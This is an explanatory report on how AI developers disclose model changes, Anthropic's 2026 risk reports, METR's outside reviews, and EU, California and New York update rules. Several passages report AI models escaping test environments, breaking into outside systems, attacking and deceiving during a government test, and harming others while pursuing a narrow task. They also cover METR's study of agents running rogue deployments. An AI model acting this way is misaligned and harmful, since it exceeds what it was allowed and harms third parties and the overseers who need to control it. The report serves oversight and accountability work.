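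Google reported how Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from Gemini 3 Pro in safety and in how often it refused requests. A customer using a model name that Google automatically points to newer models could therefore read about the effects of a switch, but would first have to notice that it had happened. To its credit, xAI used its Grok 4.1 card to correct an error in an older document, though someone who reads only the older document could miss the correction.

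Anthropic documents change mainly by publishing a new card for each new version. It also corrects existing cards, as it did for Fable 5, and publishes recurring risk reports. Like Google, it offers both fixed identifiers and convenience names that move to newer versions over time.

A host can introduce differences that the developer's documents don't cover. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API doesn't have that filter. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until September, 143 days later. Most hosts don't disclose whether they have compressed a model's weights. Together AI does disclose this, which suggests the others could too.

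### The chain of custody

Abraham and Bucknall looked for a link between the model in a safety document and the model that customers use. The document must identify the exact snapshot that the developer tested, customers must still be able to use that snapshot, and the methods must be detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. They found no link that met all three conditions at any of the nine providers.

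OpenAI documented GPT-5 extensively, but its system card doesn't link the safety scores to a specific version. The card reports scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are labels for families of versions. OpenAI's API offers a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card doesn't specify whether that snapshot produced the scores. If an auditor tests the snapshot and gets a worse result, the card may be wrong, or the auditor may have tested a different version.

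The auditor also can't determine which revision of OpenAI's usage policies applied to the tested system, because the policies cover the whole service rather than a particular version. The October addendum added two more labels, "gpt-5-aug-15" and "gpt-5-oct-3", but OpenAI didn't relate either to the August 7 snapshot. OpenAI's terms of use also restrict work on competing products, which could discourage some auditors from running the tests.

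Anthropic comes closest to passing. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, its model identifiers have referred to fixed snapshots, and it states in the Opus 4.7 card that it tested the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall give Anthropic only partial credit because some of the dangerous-capability scores don't describe the released product. Those scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards.

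When a customer's software calls a model, the reply includes the model's name, but even a precise name doesn't prove which version was used, because the provider supplies it. No provider offers a public way to verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers match the ones it tested. Replicate, a model host, partly solves this by labeling each version of a model with a hash, a code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. An evaluator can record the hash and later confirm that Replicate still offers the same version. This would help less with a closed model, since outsiders couldn't compute the hash themselves, and a hash of the weights wouldn't cover a classifier that runs separately.

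The finding that no provider passes is less damning than it sounds, because Abraham and Bucknall don't show that any provider secretly replaced a model behind a fixed identifier. Their clearest example of a name whose underlying model changed, "deepseek-chat", comes from DeepSeek's own public notes. A customer who requests a dated snapshot from a large company probably gets it, but has to trust the company about this.

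The scorecard is also limited because only one person scored the providers. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but didn't score independently. The scores use only public evidence, so they measure what companies disclose rather than how carefully they handle changes. A company that retested every change but published nothing would score badly. The paper also proposes rules for which changes should trigger disclosure or retesting.

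Outsiders could fill some of the gap by testing models repeatedly, but six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score, bans it outright. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under a clause about competing products, and news reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

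### Changes to safety frameworks

Outsiders do not know how many changes a company makes to a deployed model, so they cannot calculate what share it discloses. They can calculate this for changes to safety frameworks, because the old and new versions are both public. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the frameworks of twelve developers, traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, and compared the changes with each developer's own account of the revision.

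A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose or what follows from a test result. Some changes were partially announced. This would apply, for example, if a developer wrote that it had revised its commitments on outside testing, without mentioning that the testing had become optional. The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form, depending on how it treats such cases:

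strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

The strict rate was 64% (95% confidence interval 59 to 69%), and the lenient rate was 30%. In about a third of cases, then, the developer mentioned the general area of a change but not how the model had changed. In another 30%, the developer did not mention even the general area.

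Developers were silent about weakened commitments more often than about strengthened ones, at 70% against 52% under the strict standard, and this held in seven of the eight pairs where Zhu could compare the two. We would expect this if companies prefer to advertise good news, but it doesn't prove intent, since changelog writers may remember what they added more easily than what they dropped. Zhu also found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because he counted a change as a weakening even if it also strengthened the commitment in another respect.

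A system built on Anthropic's Claude first coded all 710 commitments behind these numbers. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and changed 56 of the codes for whether the developer had announced a change. In 46 of those cases, he recoded the change from silent to partially announced, which lowers the lenient rate but leaves the strict rate the same. He accepted the system's coding of the other 466 after finding one error in a spot check of 45.

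The reliability checks also relied on AI models, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Three fresh runs of the same model agreed closely on which changes were material. They agreed less on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent, scoring 0.76 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. Runs of the same model can repeat the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that the coding is correct. Claude was also judging documents written by its own maker. The broad result is probably sound, because a few coding errors could not explain the gap between 64% and zero, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

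Developers differ a great deal in how they report changes. xAI published four revisions without saying what had changed. Across all the companies, Zhu found nine cases in which a developer changed a file's text but kept the same address or version label. Anthropic has published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. Zhu checked one redline in full, between versions 3.0 and 3.1, and it marked all five material changes. Anthropic's written summaries of the same revision fully identified only three.

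A developer could just as easily publish a redline of a revised system card. Readers would then see the edits to the text, but not any change to the model that the developer left out of the card.

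## What have the first recurring AI risk reports shown?

Unlike a system card, a risk report is due on a schedule and can cover unreleased models, as well as safeguards that several models share. Anthropic published its first two full risk reports in February and August 2026, after a smaller trial in 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has reviewed parts of both and published its own report on four developers.

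### What Anthropic's policy requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, five weeks before the August report. It requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report has a coverage date, at most 30 days before publication, and must include every model publicly available on that date. Anthropic may add later information but doesn't promise that this information will be complete. It introduced the coverage date so that staff wouldn't have to work last-minute changes into reports meant to be more thorough than system cards.

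Anthropic must also include an unreleased internal model if it could pose significantly more risk than the models in earlier reports, either by automating research or through misalignment (pursuing goals its developer didn't intend). It must always include a model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research for the company.

If Anthropic releases a much more capable model, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks without waiting for the next report, which it does in the system card. If it keeps such a model for internal use, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the risks significantly exceed those it has already covered.

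Each report also has to cover much more history than a card for a new model. Anthropic must describe noteworthy cases since the previous report in which its safeguards changed or lapsed, even temporarily, and how they affected the level of risk. It must also reconsider decisions to use new models internally between reports, in light of anything it has learned since.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Anthropic may redact the public version for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees get the full text. Until July, the policy promised it to all staff with regular clearance.

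Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that an outsider couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a report meets both conditions, though the Trust can also request a review. The reviewers must be experts with no financial interest in Anthropic and no family, romantic or household ties to its staff. They get a version with almost no redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

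A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles in a way that automation plausibly explains and that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing normally make training nine times as effective each year, the doubled pace would make it 81 times (9 × 9) as effective. Researchers could become twice as productive without bringing progress close to that pace.

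By its own assessment, Anthropic hadn't reached the threshold in August, so its policy didn't oblige it to seek the reviews that METR wrote.

A bad report wouldn't automatically stop anything either. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did, but version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin counts the change among the company's failures. In reply, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends it as necessary flexibility, according to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Either way, the reports now matter more, because a promise to explain Anthropic's actions has replaced part of its earlier commitment on how it would act.

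### From the pilot to the first full report

Anthropic published its trial report, on Claude Opus 4, in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe it as practice for obligations the company might have later. They judged the risk that a deployed model would act on its own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic (2025) had already determined that Claude Opus 4 didn't need such a report under the policy of the time. Anthropic stopped collecting evidence on August 20 and finished writing on October 26, when the newest evidence certain to be included was 67 days old.

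The next report, a sabotage risk report that Anthropic (2026) published on February 10, 2026, also covered a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had determined that the model didn't cross the research threshold of the time, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It had foreseen this problem when it launched Opus 4.5, and had promised a report for every later model that was clearly more capable.

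Later that month, Anthropic published the first full risk report, which assessed several kinds of catastrophic risk across its AI systems. The report described both the models' abilities and the company's protections, including its security controls against the theft of model weights. A reader of the system cards would have had to gather this information from separate documents. Anthropic rated the risks from misalignment and from chemical and biological weapons as very low.

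The rating then stayed at "very low" while the risk increased. In an April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. The Fable 5 card in June originally listed the alignment risk as "low" in its summary but "very low" in a later section. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on June 25, then deliberately raised the rating to "low" seven weeks later.

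### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second full report on August 14, the full 30 days allowed after its coverage date of July 15. The report didn't have to include models released during those 30 days. It has 186 pages and covers systems including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one that Anthropic calls Model 2.

Anthropic divides its case on misalignment into eight numbered claims, so critics can challenge each one separately. For instance, it claims that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. It thinks its safeguards would probably prevent the problems it knows of from causing a catastrophe, but it is only "somewhat" confident that they would prevent one if a model had a pervasive misalignment nobody knew about.

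The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the fullest press account, reports that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low", citing recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it raised the rating because it was less certain.

The provision for adding information from after the July 15 coverage date turned out to matter more than the guaranteed coverage. Anthropic disclosed the first break-ins by its models on July 30, and AISI reported Mythos 5's attack on August 4. If Anthropic had ignored everything after July 15, it would presumably have kept the old rating and published it ten days after AISI's announcement.

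Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, but the overall rating changed only after the models had acted on them outside a test environment.

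The report also disclosed a serious lapse in Anthropic's protections against biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block dangerous biology answers didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often without a screening process that could have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewed the traffic.

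Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic therefore thinks it very unlikely that the gap caused real harm. That seems reasonable, but it depends on one of Anthropic's own models having flagged the right transcripts.

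Anthropic now considers it more likely that there are other gaps of this kind that it doesn't know about. It also revised its February assessment of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low", because it hadn't thought of the contractor platforms as a source of risk when it wrote the first report. No system card was an obvious place for this correction, because the gap lasted through several model releases and was a fault in the company's systems rather than in any one model.

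In a second lapse involving the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used it to run models outside their assigned work. Mythos Preview was available this way for about two weeks, without the biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

The public learned from the risk report that Model 2 existed. Anthropic doesn't plan to release the model, so it wouldn't have had a system card. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, by about 1.5 points on an internal index with wide error bars, and it hadn't gone through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release.

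Anthropic also asked an instance of Mythos 5 to review a draft of the misalignment section, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The model took 24 minutes and first noted its conflict of interest. It judged the draft candid on the whole but thought one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment. Anthropic published these criticisms, called them fair, and said that some deserved a more detailed response than it had time to give. The review can't count as independent, because the model was reviewing the company's assessment of that same model. But it did reveal that senior staff had argued on both sides about raising the rating, which no outsider could have known.

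The two reports are harder to compare because Anthropic changed its thresholds between them. In February, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" certain attackers. Since May, it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic concedes that its models may significantly help relevant attackers, but finds that they don't meet the new definition. In July, it also revised the threshold for automated research so that steady or slowing progress wouldn't count, even if progress would be much slower without AI tools. There are reasonable arguments for both changes, and Anthropic lists them near the start of the August report. Still, readers who see in both reports that the models are below a threshold need to check whether its definition has changed.

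### METR's reviews

METR's involvement began with the pilot. For its review, METR received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and other internal materials, got written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees (METR, 2025).

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Opus 4.6, again with unredacted access. METR also used its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete and early results from unreleased tests. It thought Anthropic had presented most of the evidence clearly but wanted more analysis in places. Anthropic sent METR a revised version on March 3, before the review came out. METR published its reviews of both versions and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision.

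METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed the February risk report's section on automated research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported that conclusion. METR doubted the surveys Anthropic had used as evidence, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR was criticizing Anthropic's argument, and the risk may still have been very low.

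Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR published a second version of its review to cover them. By August the rating for automated research was "low". A blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes that rating as unchanged since February, which conflicts with METR's account. One possible explanation is that Anthropic had already raised the rating when it revised the February report.

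On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report. METR had narrower access this time, relying only on the internal version of the report, and calls its review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. It suggested changes, but these didn't alter any of METR's conclusions.

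The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because their agreement depended on the models' limited abilities, it may not last long. Anthropic released a more capable model on September 1, before the review of the July models was published.

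METR's access then improved greatly on October 15, when Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same use of internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information.

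The first results came out on November 5. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, but the redactions mean that readers mostly have to trust METR's judgement. METR did share its overall conclusions freely and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

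One comparison between the public and private reports has become public. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of the August report described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may well have been accurate, but a doubling is central to the policy's threshold, so the public needed to know how close the estimate was.

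*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't do this job. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's reviewers. METR is also small, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks is weak on this last point, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

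The criticism came out in September, before METR's two harshest findings about the August report. Those findings show that METR is willing to contradict Anthropic in public, but they don't give METR the power to make Anthropic act.

### One month at four companies

METR has also tried a recurring report that doesn't start from a developer's own account. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same period, February 16 to March 16. It examined the risk that AI agents these companies use internally might start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without the company's knowledge or permission.

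METR judged what agents can do partly from eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. It also used public information about how AI performs in real work, and noted where evidence it would expect was missing. In a June summary of its work, METR (2026) reports that current agents can complete some programming tasks that would take people weeks. These tasks come from a benchmark called MirrorCode, in which an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code.

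To judge whether agents would attempt something harmful, METR collected incidents and charted each by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user intended and how deceptive it had been. The chart distinguishes a blunt violation of the rules from a smaller one that the agent tried to hide. An average score on a behaviour test would not show that difference.

METR argues for assessing whole companies periodically instead of single models at release, and Anthropic's August report has good examples of why. Model 2 was not released, and the classifier gap wasn't specific to any one model. Covering the same month for every company also makes comparison fairer, since companies otherwise choose their own coverage dates. The disadvantage is that METR needed the companies' participation, so a developer that declined would be missing. For the companies that did take part, METR reports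 that redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

### Did repetition or outside review reveal more?

Much of the new information came from outside the report cycle. AISI discovered Mythos 5's attack in its own test logs, and an outside tip exposed the contractors' misuse of the access key. A planned outside review led to the discovery of the fourth break-in, because Anthropic found the missed transcripts while gathering material to share with METR.

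Outsiders also did most of the testing of Anthropic's reasoning. METR found the February report's argument about automated research inadequate after Anthropic had reviewed the report internally. In October and November, METR compared private evidence with Anthropic's public wording, which ordinary readers can't do no matter how many reports the company publishes.

The recurring schedule gave Anthropic a date by which it had to state what had gone wrong since the last report and whether its earlier conclusions still held. The clearest result is the correction of the February rating, which Anthropic made without any published demand from METR. But the public didn't read about the classifier gap until August, four months after Anthropic closed it. If a rule had required Anthropic to report such a gap on discovery, people might have known months earlier. Still, The Next Web found that no rival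 had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so without a schedule the public might not have heard about the gap at all.

Mowshowitz had been sceptical of recurring risk reports but changed his mind after reading Anthropic's August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he writes that Anthropic disclosed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming, and that almost all of the 186 pages were meaningfully new. His approval assumes that Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst. METR is the only outside group that has been able to check this in any depth, and it can publish only part of what it sees.

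## Which updates do laws and codes already require?

Anthropic set its own rule that its risk reports must appear every three to six months, and it can change that rule. Other duties to update safety documents come from governments. The European Union has the most detailed set, in a code of practice that several of the largest developers have signed. California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

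### What triggers an update in the EU

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part about models with systemic risk.

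Before putting a model on the market, a company that signs the Code must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the company must justify its claim that the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This list would partly answer Mowshowitz's complaint about unstated thresholds, but the public, unlike the AI Office, may not get the full report.

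Measure 7.6 of the Code covers updates. A developer must update a Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions on the developer's own list has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to resources have changed materially or soon will, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing per answer.
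3. The model's use, or its integration into products, has changed materially or soon will.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
5. New developments suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate, for instance because better test methods exist or because old results don't carry over to real use.

A developer may therefore have to update the report for a model it hasn't changed. Mythos 5's attack during AISI's test, for instance, was arguably at least a near miss. The Code also counts incidents with similar models, so other developers might have had to reconsider their own reports.

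But an event on the list requires an update only if it undermines the justification, and the developer judges whether it does. OpenAI would probably have seen no need for a new report on the GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic. Sycophancy also isn't among the four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers do have to consider risks to public mental health when they look for other risks.

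### Deadlines and the six-month rule

When a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish a full risk assessment and the new report before releasing the change. It can reuse any part of the earlier assessment that still applies. When an update is required for another reason, the deadline is only "a reasonable amount of time" after the developer learns of the problem. Every updated report needs a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the report changed.

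The developer must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it internally, so the office may receive it when customers are already using the changed model. The deadline can be extended by up to 15 business days if the developer sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith.

Developers must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. They can skip this update in three cases:

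- The model's capabilities, tendencies and access to resources haven't changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk the developer has identified. This involves a comparison with a reference model that either predates the Code or has been through a full assessment.

The six-month rule forces the developer to check twice a year whether the model has changed, but it isn't strictly a periodic update because unchanged models are exempt. If outsiders learn something new about an unchanged model, only the five kinds of triggers can lead to an update.

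### A worked example

Suppose a developer releases its most capable model on January 15 and gives the AI Office a Model Report that day. On March 16, it adds a tool that lets the model control a web browser. On July 28, it releases a more capable successor.

If the developer decides that the browser tool undermines its January justification, it has to complete a new assessment and report before March 16. The next scheduled update would then be due around September 16. By then the successor will have been out for seven weeks, and if the old model is no longer among the developer's most capable, the schedule won't apply to it.

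If the developer decides instead that the tool makes little difference, it sends nothing in March, and the scheduled update is due by July 15. It can't use the exemption for unchanged models, because the tool gave the model access to something new and the exemption doesn't cover models with even small changes. But the successor comes out 13 days after the deadline, so the developer can use the exemption for upcoming releases. The January report could then be the only one the AI Office ever receives about the old model, even if customers use it with the browser tool for years.

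This could easily happen. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months, so neither of the first two remained its newest model for six months. A strict regulator could still treat a recently replaced model as one of the company's most capable, since the Code doesn't specify how many models can count as most capable.

### Monitoring, incidents and publication

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor their models after release, partly to find out whether a Model Report needs an update. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, paying people who report flaws, and watching public forums for signs of misuse. Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators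 who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These requirements may help researchers who currently face terms of use that restrict benchmarking, although each developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators.

Incident reports have much shorter deadlines than Model Reports. Under Measure 9.3, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days after resolving it. The initial deadlines run from the day the developer learns of its model's involvement. Anthropic found its fourth break-in about seven months after it happened, so such a deadline would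 have started only when Anthropic found it.

The duty to inform the public is weaker. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of Model Reports and their updates only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can leave out sensitive commercial information, and they don't have to publish anything about a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. A system card could therefore stay unchanged on a developer's website while the AI Office holds a newer account of the same model.

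### Who must comply, and what has happened so far

The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains all of these measures.

Companies that didn't sign the Code still have to obey the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the Act's four main duties for companies with the most advanced models: testing the models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure. Regulators assume that a company following the Code meets these duties, while other companies have to show this another way. The six-month schedule comes from the Code, so a non-signatory could argue that a different procedure works as well. For models released before August 2, 2025, companies have until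 August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

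The first cases are likely to concern incidents. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The AI Office has since questioned OpenAI about this, and Anthropic about its own models' break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, describes questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on December 6 that formal investigations could open that month. None of these accounts mentions an overdue Model Report.

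Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release. The Model Report requirement has a similar gap. Reports are due only when a model reaches the market, so Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 wouldn't need one.

### California's SB 53

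California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information is enough. SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides. Smaller changes don't require a new report, and neither does new evidence about an unmodified model. SB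 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't expressly require developers to correct a report that was accurate when they published it.

Large developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Requiring a justification should reduce the unexplained revisions that Zhu found, although a developer might offer one general justification for many changes.

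The law also requires each large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, and are exempt from public records requests. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers removed an earlier requirement to publish such assessments. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

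Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, covering only certain events that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Mythos 5's attack probably wouldn't qualify, since it injured nobody and the model deceived a stranger, not its developer. The lapse in Anthropic's biology classifiers probably wouldn't either, because the company found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

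### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley (2026), describes how the amendments brought the act closer to SB 53. The two laws now use the same computing and revenue thresholds, and nearly the same rules for transparency reports and safety frameworks.

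New York is stricter about timing. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. The developer must also send summaries of internal risk every three months unless a new state office agrees to a different schedule. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

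The new office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can also consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it might be able to introduce regular public updates without a new law.

Federal policy could still weaken both states' rules. An executive order of December 11, 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order can't repeal a state law by itself, but a court ruling or an act of Congress could override one. In April 2026, Wiley still gave January 1, 2027 as the RAISE Act's effective date.

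### How companies apply the rules

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, to meet both the Californian and the European requirements. The framework commits the company to updating a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or further training that materially changes the model's capabilities. OpenAI also treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, which makes sense because a better scaffold can substantially improve the model's performance.

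OpenAI's six-month commitment is looser than the Code's. OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" the reports for its most capable models once every six months, and considers an update unnecessary if capabilities haven't "materially changed". The Code has no such qualifier, and it also counts changes in a model's tendencies and access to resources. Under OpenAI's wording, the developer in the example above might skip the July update even without a successor on the way. OpenAI's document is a public summary, so the version the AI Office receives may be stricter.

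It also lacks an explicit test for when a model is "substantially modified" under SB 53, so a customer can't tell from it which changes to ChatGPT would lead OpenAI to publish a new transparency report. The closest passage describes updates for models subject to the EU's rules.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers Anthropic's legal duties and is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its voluntary promise of regular risk reports.

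| Duty | Trigger | Interval or deadline | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: Model Report update | Something materially undermines the safety justification | Also every six months for the most capable models, with exemptions | AI Office | Summary, only where necessary |
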